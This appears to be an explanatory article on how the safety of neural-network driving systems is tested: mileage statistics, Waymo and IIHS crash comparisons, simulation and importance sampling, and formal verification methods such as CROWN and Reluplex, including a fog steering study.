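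A new version of a network can score better overall and still fail scenarios that the old version passed. Suppose the old version failed 10 out of 10,000 test scenarios and the new one fails 6. The new version might have fixed eight of the old failures and introduced four new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021), which studies this problem in image classification, calls such new errors "negative flips" and presents a training method that reduces them. Reducing these errors does not show that there are none in situations outside the test set.

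Using separate modules reduces the problem but does not remove it. If engineers retrain only the perception network, the planner's code stays the same and its tests remain valid for the inputs they used. But the planner may now receive different inputs. The new perception network might detect pedestrians earlier but report their positions less steadily, which could make the car repeatedly apply and release its brakes. The team therefore has to test the planner with the new network, and then test the complete car.

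The safest response to any change is to repeat all the tests, but this is expensive. Ghalan and colleagues say that in simulation, too, changing one parameter means running the whole campaign again. ISO/PAS 8800 groups retraining with re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, and also covers regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Borg and colleagues conclude from NASA-funded research on neural networks in aircraft that engineers should record the training data, network design and learning algorithm behind every version they test, because one version's test results do not automatically carry over to the next.

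## What road miles and simulation can prove

Engineers who can't check a network against a written definition of a pedestrian can still let it drive and count what goes wrong. They don't need to understand the network to do this, but fatal crashes are so rare that engineers can learn little about them from a short record. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of doing the same.

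### How many miles without a death

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is r, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If this chance is only 5%, a fleet that completes n miles without a death is probably safer than r. For a chosen confidence level C, we need the distance at which

(1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − r). When r is very small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

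n = −ln(1 − C) / r

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This distance is −ln(0.05), or 3.00, divided by the death rate. Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

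The 95% means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have at least one death in 275 million miles 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the cars are safe. A fleet with one death can still pass, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles as the benchmark, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

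The formula gives the shortest possible test, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The random variation in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. This equals 0.2 when x is 96. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths.

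To show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, the distance depends on how much safer it is. If H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + z) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and z sets the chance that a truly safer fleet will pass. For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, z = 0 gives 5 billion miles but only an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% requires z = 0.84 and about 11 billion miles. With the same 80% chance, a fleet with a death rate 5% below the human one would need 215 billion miles.

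Bigger improvements are much easier to demonstrate. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% lower than the human rate, it would average 1.3 deaths in 578 million miles, compared with 6.3 for human drivers. The formula above is unreliable for so few deaths, but an exact calculation gives the fleet an 87% chance of passing at that distance.

The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. A reply on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted the 8.8 billion miles but questioned the fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years instead of 400. However, 100,000 cars would then be on the road before anyone had the result.

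### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo regularly updates a published comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

This is close to the 275 million miles in the formula, but it does not count as passing the test. The formula requires a record without deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It includes them in a category called "serious injury or worse". In the notes to the previous edition of the comparison, Waymo explains that it has not driven far enough for a result on fatal crashes alone to be statistically significant.

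The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because the human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix.

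Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably favours human drivers in the comparison.

The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals were calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. They don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

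| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone can't plausibly explain differences this large, and neither can the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The serious-crash figure is less certain because Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

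Results for single cities can rest on very few crashes. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company's cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 30% chance of having none. The reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments, though, were statistically significant.

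### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method to compare the same company with human drivers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written descriptions of crashes involving level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

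This removed most of the crashes, because companies had to report even very slight contact. The researchers judged 22% of 736 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. According to Collision Repair Mag, driverless Waymo cars had 64 reportable crashes in almost 50 million miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of about 4.1.

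IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. The results for all reportable crashes varied more between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means little because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance that would produce about two crashes at the study's average human rate.

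Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. In Waymo's more recent data on injury crashes, front-to-rear crashes show the smallest significant reduction, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, instead of the 404 that human drivers would have had.

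Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). They say the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its cars' effect on existing traffic, which includes those drivers. It also cites a study of insurance claims over more than 25 million miles, then still under peer review. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer cars account for only a small part of the difference.

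Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and understate unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. A fleet with a good average may still keep making one strange mistake. Teoh and colleagues recall that a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. That crash was one of two that each helped to end a company's driverless programme, yet it would hardly have changed an average crash rate.

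The data may not be good enough for the larger fleets to come. Only Waymo published enough mileage for the IIHS comparison, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash report is unsustainable. CBT News quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

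### A record of past versions

Strong evidence shows that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. This evidence covers the whole service, including remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations and an onboard layer that checks planned trajectories, so it doesn't show how safe a neural network would be without them. Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars driving with nobody inside, but this can't explain most of it because airbag deployments fell by a similar amount.

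Waymo could collect this record only by putting the cars on the road. Before it releases a new version, it decides whether that version is safe enough through a safety case and a set of tests, not through the comparison.

The record also combines many software versions. Retraining can introduce failures that the old version did not have, so a good average over 271 million miles may include a worse version near the end. Waymo could test one version separately by driving it far enough. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the zero-failure formula requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash. In June 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its whole fleet could drive that distance in less than four weeks. The same test for deaths, at the national rate, would take about 16 months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software by then.

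The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow, so a company that wants to operate in snow needs other evidence before its first winter there. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

### Scenario-based testing

Most ordinary miles contain nothing difficult. In scenario-based testing, engineers skip them and test the car in short situations that might cause harm, on a test track or in simulation. Each scenario has a fixed outline and some values that can vary. For the pedestrian behind the van, these might include the car's speed, the distance at which she appears, her walking speed and the lighting.

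Ten such values with ten settings each give 10 billion versions of one scenario. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than 300 years to test them all, so engineers have to choose which ones to run.

Developers can base simulated scenarios on crash records. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its own system replacing one of the human drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because a system that doesn't speed or drive drunk will avoid starting many of the crashes that people start. But neither result covers mistakes that only a neural network would make, because records of human crashes don't contain them.

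Test scenarios can also come from a company's own cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a program called the Critic, which searches both road driving and simulation for undesirable behaviour. Engineers can use its findings to retrain the system and test it again. They can also write scenarios from expert knowledge, or let a search program adjust a scenario's values until the car fails. This last method is good at finding failures, but the share of runs that fail does not directly measure how often the car would fail on the road.

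Each scenario also needs a standard for passing. "No collision" is too strict if the pedestrian appears so late that no car could stop. Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already looking at the danger. This standard is harder to meet than one based on the average driver, who may be tired or looking at a phone.

### Sampling rare dangers more often

To turn scenario results into a crash rate, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out dangerously close to the car once in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked van. If the simulator used that rate, almost all the runs would be uneventful.

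Engineers can instead make half the runs dangerous and correct for it afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability on the road, p, divided by its probability in the test, q. The estimated crash rate over N runs is

(1/N) × Σ (p/q), adding up only the runs that end in a crash

Here, each dangerous run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the engineers run 10,000 simulations and 50 of the 5,000 dangerous ones end in a crash, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one crash per million passes. Without the extra dangerous runs, they would need about 50 million simulations to see 50 crashes.

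The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 10,000. If pedestrians actually step out at that distance once in 2,000 passes, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. The company has to get this frequency from road data, so simulation can't replace driving completely.

The other half of the test has a less obvious problem. None of the 5,000 ordinary runs ended in a crash, but by the zero-failure formula, the crash rate could still be as high as 3/5,000 at 95% confidence. That is 600 crashes per million passes, or 600 times the engineers' estimate. They can ignore this possibility only if they have a good reason to believe that ordinary passes are safe.

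To sample dangerous situations more often, engineers first need some idea of which situations are dangerous for the system they are testing. With a simple braking program, they might have one, since they know that it reacts only to distance and speed. But suppose a neural network fails when low sunlight reflects from a van's rear window. If the engineers defined danger by the pedestrian's distance, they would class these scenes as ordinary and test few of them.

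### Checking the simulator

Waymo's tens of billions of simulated miles aren't comparable to the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Simulated miles count as evidence only if the car would behave the same way, and meet the same dangers, on a real road.

Other drivers' behaviour is difficult to simulate. In a replayed recording, the car behind can't react, so it may drive through a test car that brakes early. Waymo argues that closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic gives the most realistic assessment, but the simulated drivers can introduce new errors. If they are more alert than real drivers, the test will miss crashes in which someone hits the car from behind. This error could matter a great deal, because front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

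Engineers can check a simulator in parts. They can brake a real car on a wet test track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. To check the images, they can recreate a recorded street in the simulator and see whether the perception network detects the same objects in both versions. They can also compare simulated and real driving by measuring how often the cars brake hard per thousand miles, or how much space drivers leave when they change lanes.

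A simulator that matches reality on one of these measures may not match it on another. It may reproduce braking distances accurately but render dark coats badly. An image that looks realistic to a person may lack a detail that the network uses, or contain one that never occurs on a real street. Engineers can measure whether the network's outputs agree between the simulated and real versions of the scenes they compare. But if they don't know what produced those outputs, they have less reason to expect agreement on other scenes, or after retraining.

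Engineers most need the simulator for serious crashes, but those are also where its results are hardest to check. Waymo could check a simulated injury-crash rate against 183 real crashes, but it has only about three serious crashes for the same comparison. Waymo says there is no substitute for fully autonomous driving, partly because simulations may oversimplify situations that occur on the road.

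### When two scenes count as one test

No one can test every scene, so testers have to treat some untested scenes as equivalent to those they have tested. This is easy to justify for the hand-written braking function from the previous section. If it brakes correctly for an obstacle beside a white van, it will do the same beside a blue one, because the van's colour is not one of its inputs.

A camera-based network receives the colour of every pixel. It may ignore a van's colour, or it may have learned that white vans often stop suddenly, since many of the white vans in its training data were delivery vans. A tester who sees it pass a test with a white van cannot tell which is true. She can repeat the test with a blue van, but vans also differ in other ways, such as having ladders, open doors or photographs of people on the side. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover all the inputs between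 two test cases, but with tests alone she has to guess which differences matter.

A statistician might reply that she doesn't need to know how a driving system works to estimate how often it fails. Pollsters can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote as they do, provided they ask a fair sample of voters. Similarly, the zero-failure formula contains only a confidence level and a failure rate, so it works equally well for a neural network, a hand-written program or a human driver.

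This reply is correct, and it explains why Waymo's road record is convincing even though its cars use neural networks. But it assumes that the test scenes are a random sample of those the car will meet, that there are enough of them to reveal rare failures, and that the software doesn't change. It also assumes that the tests are independent of one another, which is hard to judge in simulation.

A network might pass 10,000 runs that all take place on the same 20 simulated streets. If its failures depend on how fast pedestrians walk, and each run uses a new walking speed, the effective sample may be close to 10,000, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate. If its failures depend on something about the street, such as reflections from shop windows, the engineers have tested only 20 cases, and the limit is about 14%. To decide which limit to use, the engineers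 need to know what the network responds to.

The same problem arises when a company enters a new city. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo recently began service in Las Vegas. The five cities in its safety comparison are not a random sample that includes Las Vegas, so engineers cannot use the formula to predict crash rates there from theirs. They have to argue that the new streets are similar in the ways that affect the car's driving, or collect miles there, at first with someone at the wheel.

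## Mathematical proofs about driving networks

An image of a street with a white van can vary slightly in more ways than anyone could test. A mathematical proof, which is a form of verification rather than validation, can cover a whole set of these variations in one calculation. The engineer specifies the set of inputs and a limit on the output, and a program uses the network's weights to determine whether any input in the set could push the output past that limit.

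Most of these programs use bound propagation. They start with the range of possible inputs and calculate bounds on each layer's values in turn, ending with a range that must contain the output.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use the rule described earlier, in which a unit passes on zero if its sum is negative. Engineers call this rule ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Here is a network with one input, two such units and one output:

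y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the output y must never exceed 1.5. Testing x = −1, 0.2 and 1 gives y = 1, 0.2 and 1. These outputs are all safe, but infinitely many values of x remain untested.

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The value of −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) has the same range as ReLU(x). Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, this calculation does not prove the network is safe.

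The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as independent. The first unit outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1, so they can't both output 1. Splitting the input range at 0 solves this. If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is again between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every possible x, so y never exceeds 1 and the network is safe.

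Bounds on large networks can also be wider than the true range, but never narrower. If the bounds are within the limit, the network is safe for every input in the set. If they are outside the limit, either the network is unsafe or the calculation was too coarse, and splitting the set of inputs into smaller pieces may show which.

### Straight-line bounds

CROWN, a widely used form of bound propagation, keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. The graph of ReLU has a bend at zero, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

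ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the lower line, CROWN can use αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. In the network above, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

When we add them, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, so CROWN proves the limit of 1.5 without splitting anything. This works because the lines preserve the fact that one unit's output falls as the other's rises.

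The lines still leave some slack. At x = 0, the upper line for the first unit is at 0.5, although the unit outputs 0. In a deep network, slack in one layer widens the ranges that enter the next. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain that bounding one unit at a time limits a verifier's precision, while bounding several together is more precise but slower. They bounded only a selected few units together. With this method, the verification program Marabou solved 49% more problems than its basic version did on networks that recognise handwritten digits.

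### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU is easy to handle if the bounds show that its input is always positive, so it passes the input on unchanged, or always negative, so it outputs zero. If the input could have either sign, the ReLU is undecided, and a verifier that needs an exact answer may have to consider both cases. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of possible combinations, so n of them give 2ⁿ. That is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

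Many combinations are impossible or quickly turn out to be safe. The two units in the hand-worked network have four combinations in principle, but no x makes both inputs positive. Modern verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which alternates between splitting and bound propagation and drops a branch as soon as its bounds are inside the limit. This often saves a great deal of work, but it can't guarantee a quick answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

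Reluplex was an early answer to this problem. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement, letting some ReLU equations be temporarily wrong and repairing them one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only occasionally. Earlier specialised programs had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

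Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers about its own aircraft and another nearby, and outputs advice such as to turn. The researchers proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and is never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. Because the inputs were quantities such as speed and course, engineers could write these requirements precisely.

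### The size of the networks in VNN-COMP

Since 2020, developers of verification programs have compared their tools in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, won. It tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines and using information from each split. In the main part of the contest, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 and found an input that broke it in the other 1,182.

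The contest's test problems still include the ACAS Xu networks. Verifying one property originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished, but the contest now allows 116 seconds for each.

| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise an aircraft, from 5 inputs | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | Classify images of 32 × 32 pixels | 68,000–76,000 |
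| Traffic sign networks | Recognise road signs | 0.9–1.8 million |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million |

VGGNet16 is far larger than the other networks in the table, but it accounts for only 18 of the 3,373 problems, and some of those involve changing just one pixel of a photograph. The 94% therefore mostly reflects results on smaller networks.

A network's design, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent driving systems, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The contest's vision transformers have far fewer layers than usual, to make verification practical, and classify only about 60% of images correctly. Another problem in the contest uses a version of YOLO, a well-known design for detecting objects, in which a much smaller network replaces the main part and takes images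 of 52 × 52 pixels.

Current driving models are getting larger. Guan and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which use a language model to help turn camera images into a driving plan. Language models often have billions of parameters. A driving model with 2 billion parameters would be about 14 times the size of VGGNet16 and more than 25,000 times the size of the contest's vision transformers.

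Proofs also depend on the programs that produce them. In the 2026 contest, the organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed program and 955 for an unfinished newcomer with a known bug. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. A network very close to its limit might pass verification but exceed the limit on the car's computer. Ladner and colleagues hope that future contests will require each program to output a proof that others can check.

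Verification programs can be hard to use outside a contest. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robot car. They wanted to prove that slight changes to a camera image would barely move the predicted centre. One program did not support this kind of output without modification, two others could not process the network, a fourth stopped with an error, and a fifth returned no verdict.

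A sixth program did produce bounds. In images 112 pixels wide, it placed the centre of the road anywhere between pixels 9 and 107 if each pixel's normalised value could change by 0.001. With a change of 0.01, the range covered the whole image. Ranges this wide are useless for steering, and they could mean either that the network is very sensitive or that the bounds are loose.

### Proving that a car stays in its lane in fog

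In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues published a study that came closer to real driving. They trained four networks to steer a car from a single front camera in the CARLA simulator. Two drove on a highway and two on an arterial road, a main urban road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The researchers kept them small because bounds take more computation as a network grows, and they trained each one to copy a larger network that already drove well.

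The networks only steered. A conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph (8.94 metres per second).

To describe fog as a set of inputs, the researchers rendered two images from exactly the same position, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

A pixel with brightness 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in the foggy one has brightness 0.4 when s = 0.5. The verifier therefore deals with one unknown number, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels that could all change separately. The researchers did the same for night and low sun.

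They also needed a limit on the steering. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which left 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. A constant steering error of e radians turns a car with wheelbase L at a rate of ve/L when it travels at speed v. If the error lasts for T seconds, it moves the car sideways by about

v²T²e / (2L)

With L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668 metres when e is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks output steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the limit in their units is 0.0120.

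The researchers then used CROWN at positions along the whole route, including 133 on the arterial road. At each position they split the range of s into 16 equal parts, computed a bound for each part and kept the worst one, much as we split the input of the hand-worked network at zero. When they used only four parts, one bound was 1.07 times the limit.

Each bound is a limit on how far a network's steering can move from its own output on the clear image. The researchers averaged these deviations over the route because brief errors to the left and right largely cancel out in the car's path. They had first tried the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well. A network was "certified" for a condition if the average stayed within 0.0120 for every combination of strengths along the route. This technical use of "certified" is unrelated to approval for public roads.

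With ten possible strengths at each of 133 positions, there are 10¹³³ combinations, far more than anyone could simulate. The bound covers all of them, as well as every strength in between, and took a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

The researchers also had each network drive in the simulator under these conditions. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition.

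| Road | Trained in | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

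The proof and the drive agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose their method there and fitted the 1.85 seconds to the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane. The arterial road is the fairer test, and the proof and the drive agree in four of the six cases there.

### Failures between the test conditions

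The arterial network trained only in clear conditions stayed within the limit on average steering bias in full-strength fog and low sun, but exceeded it at some lower strengths. In fog, its bias was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. The network would therefore have passed a check done only at full strength.

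Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane in fog and low sun. But they ran the test drives in full-strength conditions, where the calculated bias was well inside the limit, and not at intermediate strengths. The method correctly rejected the network, but the peak at 0.41 can't explain why the car left its lane in full fog. The calculations and the drives may differ because the verifier used images from fixed positions along the route, while a car that starts to drift photographs the road from other positions.

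The fog result is also very close to the limit. If T were about a hundredth of a second shorter, the bias at strength 0.41 would be back at the limit. The low-sun result has a much larger margin.

The two arterial cases that drove well but were not certified have a different explanation. A test drive uses the same strength of fog along the whole road, whereas the proof allows the strength to change at every position. Suppose a network at one position steers 0.02 too far left at strength 0.4 and 0.01 too far right at full strength, and at the next position these two errors are swapped. If the fog has the same strength at both positions, the errors average 0.005 to the left, which is within the limit. But if the strength is 0.4 at the first position and full at the second, both errors are 0.02 to the left, so the average is also 0.02, which is over the limit.

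For the network trained in all four conditions, no single strength of fog or night produced a bias above the limit. When the strength could vary from position to position, however, the average bias could reach about 1.2 times the limit for both fog and night. The researchers found actual combinations of strengths that produced this bias, so the result did not come from loose bounds, and a certificate for the set of images they had described would have been false. Real fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to change at every position in exactly the way that pushes a car to one side.

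### What the steering proof leaves out

A blend of two images may not look like real weather. For example, blending a clear image with a foggy one imitates thin fog poorly for distant objects. In the usual physical model of fog, doubling the density squares the fraction of light that gets through. If full fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant sign, fog half as dense lets through 10%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps about 50% of the sign's contrast. The difference is small for a nearby lane marking. If full fog lets through 81% of its light, the figures are 90% for half-density fog and 90.5% for the blend.

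Ghalan and colleagues first tried a mathematical model of fog. It matched the simulator's images reasonably well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, so a good visual match might not be enough. They had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, which two fixed images can't represent.

A certificate also measures only how much a condition changes the steering, not whether the steering was good. On the arterial road, the certified network already drifted 1.30 feet from the lane centre in clear conditions. In low sun it drifted up to 2.19 feet, which used up the whole 0.668 metres.

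The steering limit is also proportional to 1/v², so at 40 mph it would be a quarter as large as at 20 mph if T stayed the same. The study involved no other traffic, and a separate program drove the car through the arterial road's intersections. Retraining could change the results. The researchers trained sixteen more networks for the arterial road in all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

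### From the steering angle to the car's path

The steering study used a simple formula to link the network's output to the car's position. Reachability analysis does this more completely by computing every position and speed a vehicle could reach, given the uncertainty in its current state and the actions it might take.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9 metres per second. The car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it at 4 to 5 metres per second squared, so it stops after 10.8 to 12.8 metres. If the pedestrian walks straight across the road, at any speed, she stays 18 metres ahead of where the car was when she stepped out, so the car's possible positions never overlap with hers. This proves there will be no collision if the car brakes. If she might also walk towards the car, her set of possible positions grows and may eventually overlap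 with the car's.

Describing a real vehicle takes more quantities, such as heading and rate of turn, which makes the sets of possible positions complicated. Fan, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* that precise calculations take too long for a moving car, while simpler ones make the sets too large and the car too cautious. They trained a neural network to approximate the sets faster. This may help a car react in time, but unless engineers can bound the approximation's errors, the set is no longer guaranteed to include every possible position.

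Reachability analysis can include a neural network that controls the vehicle. The verifier bounds the network's output, works out where the vehicle could go next, uses those positions as the network's next inputs, and repeats. Sasaki (2026) reports on a contest for such closed-loop problems. The contest complements VNN-COMP, which focuses on the network alone.

If the car uses a camera, the verifier must calculate where the car could be and then every image the camera could take from there. This loop lacks the second step. The steering study avoided the problem by using images from fixed positions.

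### Stating "drive safely" in pixels

Faster computers would help with large networks, but engineers would still have to specify what to prove. Every proof needs a precise set of inputs and a precise limit on the outputs. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write a condition about another aircraft's distance and course. To prove that a car brakes in every image that shows a pedestrian in its path, they would first have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and the safety standards also lack a definition of a pedestrian.

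Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They choose one known image x₀ and require that the output stay within δ of the original as long as no pixel changes by more than ε:

if |x − x₀| ≤ ε for every pixel, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

Here f(x) is the network's output. In VNN-COMP's vision transformer problems, ε is 1/255, or one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, some pixels go from the colour of her coat to the colour of the road, a much larger change than ε. The proof then no longer applies, even though the scene looks almost the same to a person.

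Making ε larger does not solve this. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce. A network might fail on random coloured noise and still drive well at night, so we would learn little from a failed proof over such a set.

Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the original output was right. If the network misses the pedestrian in x₀, a valid proof might show that it misses her in every slightly altered version too. Bukhari and colleagues also note that proofs around images in an existing data set give no real guarantee for images outside it.

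Some researchers describe the input set in terms of the scene instead of its pixels. One VNN-COMP problem uses a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The requirement is now expressed in metres, and the input has only five dimensions.

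However, the proof covers only images the first network can draw, so it leaves out motorcycles, or vans with ladders on their roofs, if the network never draws them. Engineers would have to show that the drawn images represent real streets well enough, as they must with a simulator.

Another VNN-COMP problem involves camera movements in an indoor scene, so its inputs have a clear physical meaning. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which a car travelling at 9 metres per second covers in about a millionth of a second.

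Safe outputs are also hard to define. The steering study had a clear limit because the car had to stay in its lane at a fixed speed. In traffic, the same steering angle may be safe or dangerous depending on whether a cyclist is beside the car, so a requirement has to cover what other people might do. Engineers can more easily prove things about simple rule layers that check a planned path, because these layers take named quantities such as distance and speed as inputs.

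### Proofs without reasons

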